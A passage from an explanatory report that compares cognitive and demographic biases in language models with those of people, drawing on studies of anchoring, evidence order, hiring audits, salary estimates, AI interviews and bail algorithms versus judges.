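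The study did not test people on the same problems. Many of those problems exist because people get them wrong, so a score of 0.59 doesn't show that the models do worse than people.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Psychologists often blame biases on fast, intuitive thinking, which slower thinking can correct. If the same were true of models, those that reason step by step before answering should be less biased, and more reasoning should reduce bias further. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this in 12,350 requests to seven models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3.

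The test used 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario came in a plain version and in a version with something added that ought to make no difference, such as an irrelevant number. The models answered by choosing a point on a scale, and Kraishan scored the change as

bias = direction × (average with the addition − average without it) / (number of options − 1)

The direction is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the answer moved the way a person's would. If a model's average on an 11-point scale rises from 5 to 6.6 after it is given a high number, its anchoring score is 0.16.

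| Bias | Average score |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.16 |
| Availability | −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 |
| Confirmation | −0.14 |
| Framing | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 |

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep investing in a failing project, and loss aversion means giving losses more weight than equal gains. Only anchoring moved the models in the same direction as people. Framing reliably moved them in the opposite direction, which is still a bias because the wording shouldn't matter. Five scenarios each were too few to establish the other four results. The large score for loss aversion may not be an error, since Kraishan notes that an agent who chose the highest average payoff would produce the same pattern.

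Reasoning did not reliably change bias. Bias was slightly larger with reasoning in all four model families, but the average difference was only 0.03, which could easily be chance. Bias also didn't fall reliably as models reasoned for longer. However, two of the four reasoning models reasoned very little. Claude Haiku 4.5 was allowed up to 8,192 tokens, the fragments of words in which models process text, but used about 620 on average. GPT-5.1 used just under 120, whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 used more, about 1,300 to 1,600 on average. The experiment can't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning.

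It also concerned judgement calls, whereas Avena and colleagues found that reasoning generally helped on counterintuitive problems with a provable answer. Intermediate steps let a model check a calculation, but they may help less with an estimate that isn't based on one.

Instructing the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering looked more promising. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios that tested it, but the average reduction was only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect. With so few scenarios, the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The instruction is worth testing again, but an employer shouldn't rely on it yet.

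### Copying people, including their mistakes

The simplest explanation for human-like errors is that models imitate the people whose text they learned from. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B would stop copying a behaviour once they learned that it was a mistake.

They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that the two were worth the same. The models also read that people preferred, say, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. This doesn't show which currency people like, because anyone would rather have 28 than 26 of something with the same value. GPT-4o still concluded every time that people preferred Tenits, and both models then tended to favour that currency in their own choices, though less so when it would cost them money.

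The next experiment concerned loss aversion, which economists measure by how heavily someone weighs a loss compared with an equal gain. A value of 1 means the two count equally, and a value of 2 means losing $5 counts as much as winning $10. The models were given invented results about people who could accept or refuse a series of coin tosses. Qwen's own value was 1.74 after a report that people had been loss averse and about 0.94 after a report of the opposite. The number of people in the report, 10,583 or 43, made almost no difference, and the value of 1.74 was the same for both. Human researchers also trust small samples too much, but Qwen seemed to ignore sample size completely.

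Real research papers had a similar effect. GPT-4o's value was 1.09 without a paper. It rose to 1.79 when the model read the abstract of a review that reported strong loss aversion, even though the review presented this as a distortion. It was 1.04 with an abstract that reported hardly any loss aversion. Qwen's value changed much less.

The prompt in this experiment told the models to answer using only the information provided, so they may have been following instructions rather than failing to understand that loss aversion is a bias. The study by Bini and colleagues offers better evidence, because obedience can't explain its results. They gave their models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them explicitly to avoid the mistakes it described, but rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like ones rose by about 20%.

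Both studies put the human behaviour in the prompt, so they don't directly show what models learn in training. But if a model copies an error from one abstract, thousands of similar descriptions in its training data probably affect it too.

Training on raters' preferences is another possible cause. Bini and colleagues suggest that it may explain why more advanced models have more human-like preferences. Kraishan suggests that heavy preference training may have overcorrected newer models, so that they now err in the opposite direction from people. Neither study tested its suggestion, and because preference training could produce both patterns, it doesn't yet explain either. Kraishan does cite earlier work by Itzhak and colleagues, who found that training models to follow instructions can introduce biases that the original models lacked. Preference training more plausibly explains the effect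 of misleading hints, since raters may like answers that agree with them.

### Order and length

Some errors seem to come from the way models process text. The order of evidence shouldn't affect how much it counts, but people often give more weight to what they heard last. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal background. All of them rated guilt in simplified versions of six real criminal cases, from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). The incriminating evidence came first half the time and last the other half. Some participants also gave a provisional rating halfway through.

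The table shows how much higher the average final rating was when the incriminating evidence came last.

| | One rating | With a provisional rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o was at least as sensitive to the order of evidence as people were, while GPT-5.2 was much less so. Giving a provisional rating increased the effect for people and both models. It also made GPT-4o's final ratings harsher whichever evidence came first, which did not happen with people. Telling the models to act as a legal expert, take their time, or be ready to justify their rating did not reliably remove the order effect, though the instruction to take its time reduced it slightly in GPT-4o. An office that uses such a model can at least run each case in both orders, which a judge can't do, because the model keeps no memory of the first run.

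Older models were also sensitive to the order of the options. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to choose between pairs of items, then swapped their order. The choice depended on the order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama and 66% for Qwen. On opinion questions, all three picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% by chance. Telling them to judge each option on its merits greatly reduced this tendency, but similar advice about anchoring and other errors of judgement made those errors slightly worse.

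A model that tends to pick the first option would favour the same applicants as a recruiter who stops reading early, even though the model has processed every CV.

Language models can also do worse when their input is long. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document was near the beginning or the end. When it was in the middle of a long set, GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse than it had with no documents at all. These models are now very old, but SciTechDaily reports a related weakness in GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Researchers led by Suketu Patel gave them the Stroop task, which involves naming the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. As the task got longer, the models gave wrong answers more often, whereas people can usually keep to the instruction.

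The amount of text a model accepts is a poor guide to how well it uses all of that text. Models have far more capacity than people, who run short of time and attention, but can still spread it unevenly.

### Which human errors have faded?

Most of these findings come from models that are no longer among the best. The 12 models in the economic tests date from 2024 or earlier, as do the models in the studies of copying and option order. The study of longer reasoning used models from 2025, and the probability puzzles were tested on models current in the first half of 2026.

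The most recent evidence comes from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026). In the autumn of 2026, Jhang tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and the small Qwen3-8B. This is the closest any of the studies came to testing the strongest models of late 2026.

Language models had almost stopped neglecting base rates when the figures were laid out clearly. Suppose 1% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about an 8% chance of having the condition, though many people would guess something near 90%. Jhang wrote new problems like this, and all the models came close to the correct answers. Because the problems were new, the models can't simply have remembered the solutions, though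 they could have remembered the method. When the figures were scattered through a story, GPT-4o-mini was off by 11 percentage points on average and Qwen3-8B by 30, but this was a pilot with only four problems and two models, one small and one old.

The conjunction error has also become weaker. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and one setting of Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly rated the combination as less likely than its less likely part, even though each question came in a separate request. The models were slightly more consistent when they saw all the questions together. They also showed no reliable preference for an option labelled as the current arrangement or the default when the prompt made clear that the label was random.

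Hindsight bias makes people who know an outcome think they would have predicted it. Jhang asked models how likely an outcome was, then told them in a separate request that it had happened and asked them to ignore that and estimate again. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower estimates the second time, the opposite of the human error. Claude's estimates were about four points higher without the instruction to ignore the outcome, so part of the reversal may be overcorrection in response to that instruction.

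Anchoring is harder to judge. The models saw a random number that was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5, and then estimated that value. The anchoring index is

[ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

The anchoring index is 0 if the random numbers have no effect on the estimates and 1 if the estimates move in full proportion to the numbers. Qwen3-8B scored 0.95, so its estimates followed the numbers almost completely. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04. If the true value were 300 and the anchors 450 and 200, that would mean estimates of about 305 and 295. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no reliable effect. The test was uninformative for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash because they could already answer too many of the questions, and anchors have little effect when the answer is known.

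The newer models may therefore resist anchoring only where they know the facts. In the management scenarios, which had no correct answer to recall, even GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted their answers towards the irrelevant number. Much of a recruiter's work also has no correct answer to recall. For example, a model that has just read one applicant's salary demand doesn't know a correct figure to offer the next applicant.

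## Who discriminates more when hiring?

Hiring allows the closest comparison between people and language models, because researchers can give both the same test. In a paired audit, researchers submit two applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name. The callback gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of each group that reach the next stage. If 25% of applicants with one kind of name hear back and 22% of those with another kind do, the gap is three points. The researchers assign the names at random, so differences in ability can't explain a gap that persists over thousands of applications.

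### What audits of employers found

Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known audit of hiring in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs under names such as Emily and Greg or Lakisha and Jamal. About 9.7% of the applications with distinctively white names led to a callback, compared with 6.5% of those with distinctively Black names, so the callback rate for white names was about 50% higher.

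Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022) ran a much larger audit, with about 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the biggest US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. Close to a quarter of all applications got a response, so white applicants heard back roughly a tenth more often than Black applicants. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the responses that Black applicants lost. Men and women heard back about equally often on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

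*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives a lower figure for this experiment, 1.6 points, and describes it as the gap within employers. A within-employer gap compares only applications to the same employer for the same type of job. This matters if, for example, Black applicants apply more often to companies that rarely call anyone, because the raw gap would then partly reflect where they applied. But Kline and colleagues sent Black and white applications to each vacancy in pairs, so there should have been little to adjust for. The raw figure of 2.1 points therefore seems the better benchmark.

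### The same audit for language models

Gao and colleagues invented four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Their names came from the lists in the two experiments on employers. The researchers presented one candidate at a time to each of 14 models and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

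A pair affects the gap only if its two candidates get different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference of 510 pairs, out of 24,024, favours white candidates by 2.12 percentage points, almost exactly the gap Kline and colleagues found among employers.

The table lists the models roughly in order of release. Positive gaps favour white candidates or men, and negative gaps favour Black candidates or women. The last column gives the share of Black–white pairs in which the two candidates got different answers.

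| Model | Callback rate | White minus Black | Men minus women | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 | 8.1% |
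| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | no result | 6.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

None of the 13 later models favoured white candidates. Seven clearly favoured Black candidates, and four showed no reliable gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast slightly favoured Black candidates, but with 14 models tested, gaps that small could be due to chance. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured men. Of the other twelve, ten favoured women and two showed no gap, though Gemma's gap in favour of women was small enough to be due to chance.

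Gao and colleagues regard a gap in either direction as a failure to treat applicants equally. They suspect that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them closer to it. The race gap in OpenAI's models, for example, went from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. Their explanation is plausible, but the study did not compare any model before and after post-training. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model from 2023, so the evidence that the gap reversed across generations depends on one early model.

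GPT-5.4-mini had almost no race gap, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 7.4% of pairs, more often than GPT-3.5-turbo did (see the last column of the table). The differences went in both directions and cancelled out. By the definitions used for the accounting recruiter, GPT-5.4-mini was less biased than the old model but noisier. Some of this may be ordinary variation, because models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, even on their most predictable setting, but that is still not a good reason for an applicant to lose an interview.

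### How far can we trust the comparison?

Callback gaps are hard to compare when callback rates differ. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, whereas the employers responded to about a quarter. Because the model accepted so many, its two-point gap between white and Black candidates was a small relative difference in acceptances, about 92% against 90%. But it rejected Black candidates over a quarter more often than white ones, about 10% against 8%.

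US federal agencies instead compare selection rates as a ratio. They generally treat a rate below four fifths of the most selected group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disproportionately excludes a group. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit, the Black rate was about two thirds of the white rate, which would fail this test. In the newer audit it was about nine tenths, which would pass. Every model passes on race, but Claude 3 Haiku narrowly fails on gender because it accepted about 22% of men and 28% of women.

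The task was also artificial. The models received the company, job title, location and date of each advertisement, but no description of the work, and had to answer in one word. Gao and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 family. Most of the models were small or cheap versions, such as Haiku, Flash and mini. A firm with thousands of applications might well choose one of these to save money, but the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would behave.

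*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 CVs and found that numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. A model could therefore rate one group slightly lower without the difference appearing in its pass-or-fail decisions. Roy and colleagues looked for such differences by varying names associated with race and ethnicity, and Indian surnames associated with caste, but found little or no bias.

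Changing only the applicant's name may be too obvious a test of bias in models, which could recognise Lakisha and Jamal from the many articles about the 2004 study. In the dialect experiments, models that described African Americans favourably when asked directly still judged people harshly for writing in African American English. A name-only audit could therefore miss a bias that appears when a cover letter or an interview transcript reveals the applicant's background less directly.

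Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports a different result for three models that match CVs to job descriptions by comparing their numerical representations. White-associated names did better in 85.1% of the comparisons and Black-associated names in 8.6%. These percentages measure how often one group did better, not by how much. The reversal among chatbots may therefore not extend to every kind of model an employer might use.

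An and colleagues (2025) had models score about 361,000 CVs and found higher scores for women but lower ones for Black men. This suggests that models can favour Black candidates or women on average without favouring every subgroup. Karvonen and Marks (2025), by contrast, found gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates once they added realistic details about the employer.

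The baseline for people also has limits. Its great advantage is that it comes from real decisions, but some of the companies probably used software to filter applications, so it doesn't measure human judgement alone. The two audits of employers also ended before anyone was hired. An employer who invites both groups equally often can still discriminate at the interview or when setting pay.

### Who gets the higher salary estimate?

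A model that invites women to interview more often may still value their work less. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymous CVs and made twelve versions of each, one male and one female for each of six ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name, title, pronouns and some descriptive words. One applicant appeared as Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and as Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

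Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert trained in fairness. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The differences between ethnic groups were less consistent. On average, Asian versions ranked highest and white and Native American versions lowest, although the models often failed to identify the ethnic group of the white and Native American versions.

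The main experiment changed both the name and the wording, so it can't show which one the models responded to. Keita and colleagues therefore made extra versions of 300 CVs that combined a man's name, title and pronouns with the wording of the female version, and the reverse. The table shows the results for the ordinary recruiter as a percentage of the average estimate for the original female versions.

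| Model | Effect of a male name, title and pronouns | Effect of the male wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41 | +1.03 | +0.62 |
| DeepSeek | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 |
| Llama | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 |
| Mistral | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 |

The male wording raised the estimate in every case. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models and lowered it slightly in GPT-4o-mini, though that decrease could be chance. When the models played the senior expert, only Llama showed a reliable effect of the name, title and pronouns. We can't attribute this difference to the fairness training mentioned in the prompt, because the two roles also differed in experience and working methods.

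GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points in the callback audit, but in Keita and colleagues' main experiment it gave the male versions about $900 more a year. That salary gap disappeared when only the name, title and pronouns changed, so the model seems to have set higher salaries because of the wording the researchers had given to the men, not because of the name alone. This partly resolves the apparent contradiction between the two results.

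Paying more for those words may not be gender bias, since a company may have good reason to pay a technical lead more than a people manager. But if two people did the same work and one gets the less valuable description because she is a woman, the unfairness occurs before anyone sets a salary. The models in this experiment were also fairly old, and one of them, GPT-3.5, has since been retired.

### When AI writes the CV as well

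Applicants increasingly use AI to write the CVs that other AI systems evaluate. Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote almost 17,300 CVs for each gender across 54 occupations. ChatGPT made the women younger and less experienced than the men, then gave the women's CVs lower scores.

Kenza Elass and colleagues studied both stages with newer and larger models in *Automating inequality?* (PNAS, November 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models each wrote 60 CVs for each of 98 occupations, 35,280 in total, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. The researchers then removed direct references to gender and trained a classifier to guess whether each CV was for a man or a woman. It was right 81% of the time. Deleting names from CVs like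 these would therefore leave much of the information about gender in place.

The models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, came from families that large employers might use. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, reports that women's CVs more often emphasised friendliness and a willingness to help colleagues, which rarely lead to promotion. The models scored women about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where at most a tenth of workers are women, and higher by about the same amount in occupations where over 80% are women. They also scored an identical CV differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender, so the wording was not the sole cause.

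Across all occupations, the average gap was close to zero. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School points out that a system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. He thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. In *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*, General (2026) reports that an audit of the commercial hiring tool pymetrics could miss racial gaps for the same reason if it pooled all the tool's jobs.

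A small difference in scores can become a larger difference in pass rates when an employer applies a cut-off. Suppose men's scores are spread evenly between 60 and 100, women's between 58 and 98, and anyone who scores 80 or more passes. The women's average is only 2.5% lower, but 50% of the men pass and only 45% of the women. Elass and colleagues' simulated screening produced a similar gap in the occupations with the fewest women, where a woman's chance of passing was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. That is more than twice the race gap that Kline and colleagues found among employers, though it applies only to one group of occupations.

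The models also recommended salaries 1.6% lower on average for women when the prompt stated their gender, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. In occupations with large pay gaps, the difference could reach about $186. When a name was the only signal of gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 recommended more. Asking the models to be neutral changed little, but telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%.

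Similar patterns appear outside the United States. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) created over 14,000 CVs based on the Mexican labour market and switched the name and stated gender on each. Presenting a woman as a man raised her score for jobs such as truck driver, while presenting a man as a woman raised his score for nursing and primary school teaching.

People may not be very different from the models here. The companies in Kline and colleagues' audit also had an average gender gap near zero, with some favouring men and others women, and much of the variation depended on industry. The models' preference for whichever gender already dominates an occupation looks more like a pattern copied from the labour market than a bias of their own.

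### Choosing between two candidates

Employers often choose between finalists, and comparing candidates directly can reveal preferences that don't show when each is rated separately. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. He then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 occupations and about 30,700 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. Every model favoured women, including those that reasoned before answering.

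The preference almost vanished when the models rated one CV at a time on a scale from 1 to 10. Women scored less than a tenth of a standard deviation higher overall, and no single model showed a reliable difference. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the woman, men and women did equally well. This confirms that the CVs were evenly matched and that the models had been responding to gender. Adding a line stating each candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9%.

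The order of the CVs mattered more than the gender of the candidates. The models chose whichever candidate came first 63.5% of the time. Since each woman appeared first in one version of the comparison and second in the other, the two figures can be combined:

| | Woman chosen | Man chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Woman listed first | 70% | 30% |
| Man listed first | 43% | 57% |

A man whose CV came first could therefore gain more from the order than he lost from the preference for women. An employer can cancel out the order effect by running every comparison in both orders, but the preference for women would remain. Roy and colleagues also found that order changed the models' choices between pairs of CVs, so the effect isn't limited to one experiment.

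The models Rozado tested and those tested by Elass and colleagues both followed the existing division of labour between men and women. In Rozado's study, women did better in occupations where more of the workers were women, with a correlation of 0.48. But his models also had a general preference for women, who came out ahead even in occupations dominated by men, though for carpenters the preference was too small to distinguish from chance. His models were older, and he used names where Elass and colleagues mainly stated the applicant's gender, so it is hard to say what caused the difference between the studies.

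It is also unclear how people would do on the same test, because Rozado did not give his pairs of CVs to recruiters. The audits of employers measure whether each applicant gets a response, which is a different task. His 13.8-point difference between the women's and men's shares can't be compared directly with a two-point callback gap, because a forced choice between equal candidates turns even a slight preference into a decision.

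### When AI conducts the interview

The tests of models described so far all used invented applicants. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) ran a field experiment with about 70,000 real applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, after reviewing each applicant's interview and standardised test.

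Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by humans (about 9.7% versus 8.7%), although professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would produce worse results. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be working there after 30 days. The last figure covers everyone who applied, so it mainly reflects the larger number who started. Among those who started, the two groups stayed at about the same rate.

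Judging by the transcripts, this may be because the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to the job, which gave good applicants more chances to say something useful. Recruiters gave applicants interviewed by the AI higher interview scores, but also relied more on the standardised test in their decisions. Given the choice, 78% of applicants preferred the AI.

Applicants were also about half as likely to report gender discrimination after an AI interview, roughly 3% compared with 6%. This is the closest the experiment comes to measuring bias, but it measures only what applicants perceived. An AI interviewer may treat people more equally because it asks everyone similar questions in the same tone. But applicants may also be less inclined to suspect a machine of discrimination, as the Exeter survey would lead us to expect of anyone who has just been thinking about human recruiters.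 A higher offer rate doesn't show that AI interviews are less biased, because offers can rise for everyone while the gap between men and women stays the same.

Because people made the final decisions, the experiment provides evidence about using AI to interview candidates but very little about using it to judge them. It does show that the two jobs can be separated. An employer who worries about a model's preferences could have it collect information and leave the scoring to people, although they would bring their own biases. Having a model recommend and a person approve offers less protection than it seems to. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment on CV screening in which a model's biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions.

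### The answer depends on the group and the measure

Most recent models discriminate less by race than employers do, at least when a name is the only signal of race. Among the 13 models released after GPT-3.5-turbo, only Llama 3.1 8B had an average callback gap larger than the 2.1 points found among employers, and its gap favoured Black candidates. Replacing typical human screening with one of the other 12 models would probably reduce the average difference between Black and white applicants. This is less certain for tools built on a different kind of model, or for applications that reveal race in other ways.

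The models have no clear advantage over employers on gender. Employers in the largest US audit treated men and women about equally on average, while most of the newer models in the matching audit favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku's gap of 5.8 points was larger than any average gap between groups in either audit of employers. In other tests, models estimated lower salaries for women and gave them lower scores in occupations dominated by men. An employer could therefore pass an audit of its invitations while using a model that recommends unequal pay.

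Evidence comparing humans with AI models is most limited for other groups. Lippens and colleagues (2023) reviewed almost all the hiring audits published between 2005 and 2020 and found that employers discriminated against older, disabled and less attractive applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. Few studies have tested models for these biases. Glazko and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 ranked a CV lower when it listed awards related to disability, although awards normally help an applicant.

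## Who is more biased in courts, medicine and lending?

Hiring audits show whether equally qualified applicants get the same answer, but usually not how well they would have done the job. In courts and banks, later events can show whether a decision was right. A released defendant comes back to court or doesn't, and a borrower repays or defaults. So researchers can compare people and machines on accuracy as well as equal treatment, though they usually learn the outcome only for people who got a favourable decision.

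### Predicting who will come back to court

Police in the United States make about 12 million arrests a year. Within about 24 hours, a judge decides whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail. *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* (Mullainathan, 2019) puts the average wait at two to three months in most places, long enough to lose a job. By law, the judge should consider only whether the defendant is likely to miss court or, in some states, to endanger the public, and not whether the defendant is guilty. A predictive model therefore suits bail decisions better than parole decisions, in which the risk of reoffending is one consideration among many.

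Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model to rank defendants in New York City by risk. Testing the model was harder than training it, because when it would have released someone the judge jailed, nobody can find out whether that defendant would have returned to court. The judge may also have had a good reason that isn't in the file, such as how the defendant behaved in the courtroom.

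The researchers dealt with this partly by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of 100. The two groups of 100 should be similar. The model can then pick 20 of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants to jail, which leaves 70. The researchers don't have to guess how those 70 would behave, because the records show what they did after release. If nine of them missed court, compared with 12 of the 70 released by the strict judge, the model chose better at the same release rate.

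It also doesn't show what would happen if people whom even lenient judges would jail were released. To estimate the effect of replacing the judges entirely with the model, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. In that simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the jail population fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider, but violent crime fell too.

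The racial results depended on what the researchers asked the model to do. When it only minimised risk, it jailed about 32.4% of Black defendants, compared with 31% for the judges. When the researchers required equal release rates for all races, Mullainathan reports, the model kept nearly all of its advantage over the judges. The model could therefore be both more accurate and more equal than the judges, but it became more equal only when the researchers required it.

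Mullainathan adds that about 85% of the people in Rikers Island, New York's main jail, come from minority groups, so those groups would gain most from a smaller jail population. This benefit depends on the city using the better predictions to release more people, rather than to cut crime while keeping the jail as full as before.

### Judges and algorithms on the same cases

A difference in release rates doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in risk. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) therefore compares white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning that if released, either both would miss court or be arrested again, or neither would.

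Nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, but the method needs only the average misconduct rate for each race. A judge who released everyone would reveal that average. No such judge exists, so the researchers extended the trend from the judges who released the most defendants. For example, if judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of white defendants see misconduct rates of 26%, 29% and 32% among those released, a straight line gives 35% for a judge who releases everyone. The actual estimates were about 35% for white defendants and 44% for Black defendants.

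Judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. Differences in the defendants' risk of misconduct explained only about a third of this gap. The other 4.2 points arose because judges treated equally risky people differently, and 87% of judges treated Black defendants worse in this way. Racial bias and statistical discrimination both contributed to this unequal treatment.

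In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021), the same economists then tested two algorithms on the same 595,186 cases. Neither algorithm used race, and the economists set both to release about 73% of defendants, as the judges had.

| Decision-maker | White minus Black release rate | Gap at equal misconduct potential |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6.8 points | 4.2 points |
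| Machine-learning model | 10.4 points | 7.9 points |
| Simpler regression model | 9.1 points | 6.7 points |

By this measure, the algorithms discriminated more than the judges. The 4.2 points are the most conservative estimate for judges, so the true difference between the two may be smaller. Inconsistent decisions can also lower the measured gap. A judge who released 73% of defendants by lottery would have no gap, because every defendant would have the same chance of release, whatever their risk. Some of the judges' advantage may therefore come from inconsistency, which is a poor reason to prefer them.

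Rambachan and colleagues described a reversal in which a model trained on released defendants can favour the group that judges treated more harshly. The result also shows the limits of that reversal, because the New York model still disadvantaged Black defendants. Missing outcomes had only a small effect on the estimate, as the gap would have been 1.2 points smaller if measured on released defendants alone.

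An algorithm that isn't given race can discriminate in this way because its other inputs can differ by race among equally risky people. Suppose Black defendants are ten percentage points more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, perhaps because of past policing. If the model adds 15 points to the risk score for such a conviction, this input raises Black defendants' scores by an average of 0.10 × 15, or 1.5 points, relative to those of the white defendants. In a linear model, the total gap is the sum of these products across all inputs.

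In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) found that a conventional linear model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of equally risky white defendants. When they subtracted the racial difference from each input before fitting the model, the gap disappeared. They also corrected for missing outcomes, which reduced the mean squared error by 12.1%. It is unclear whether a court could lawfully use such a model, because the adjustment requires knowing each defendant's race.

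These results come from simulations on past cases. In practice, judges see a risk score and decide whether to follow it. Arnold and colleagues note that studies of people working with algorithms have found mixed effects on accuracy and racial gaps.

### Two correct answers about COMPAS

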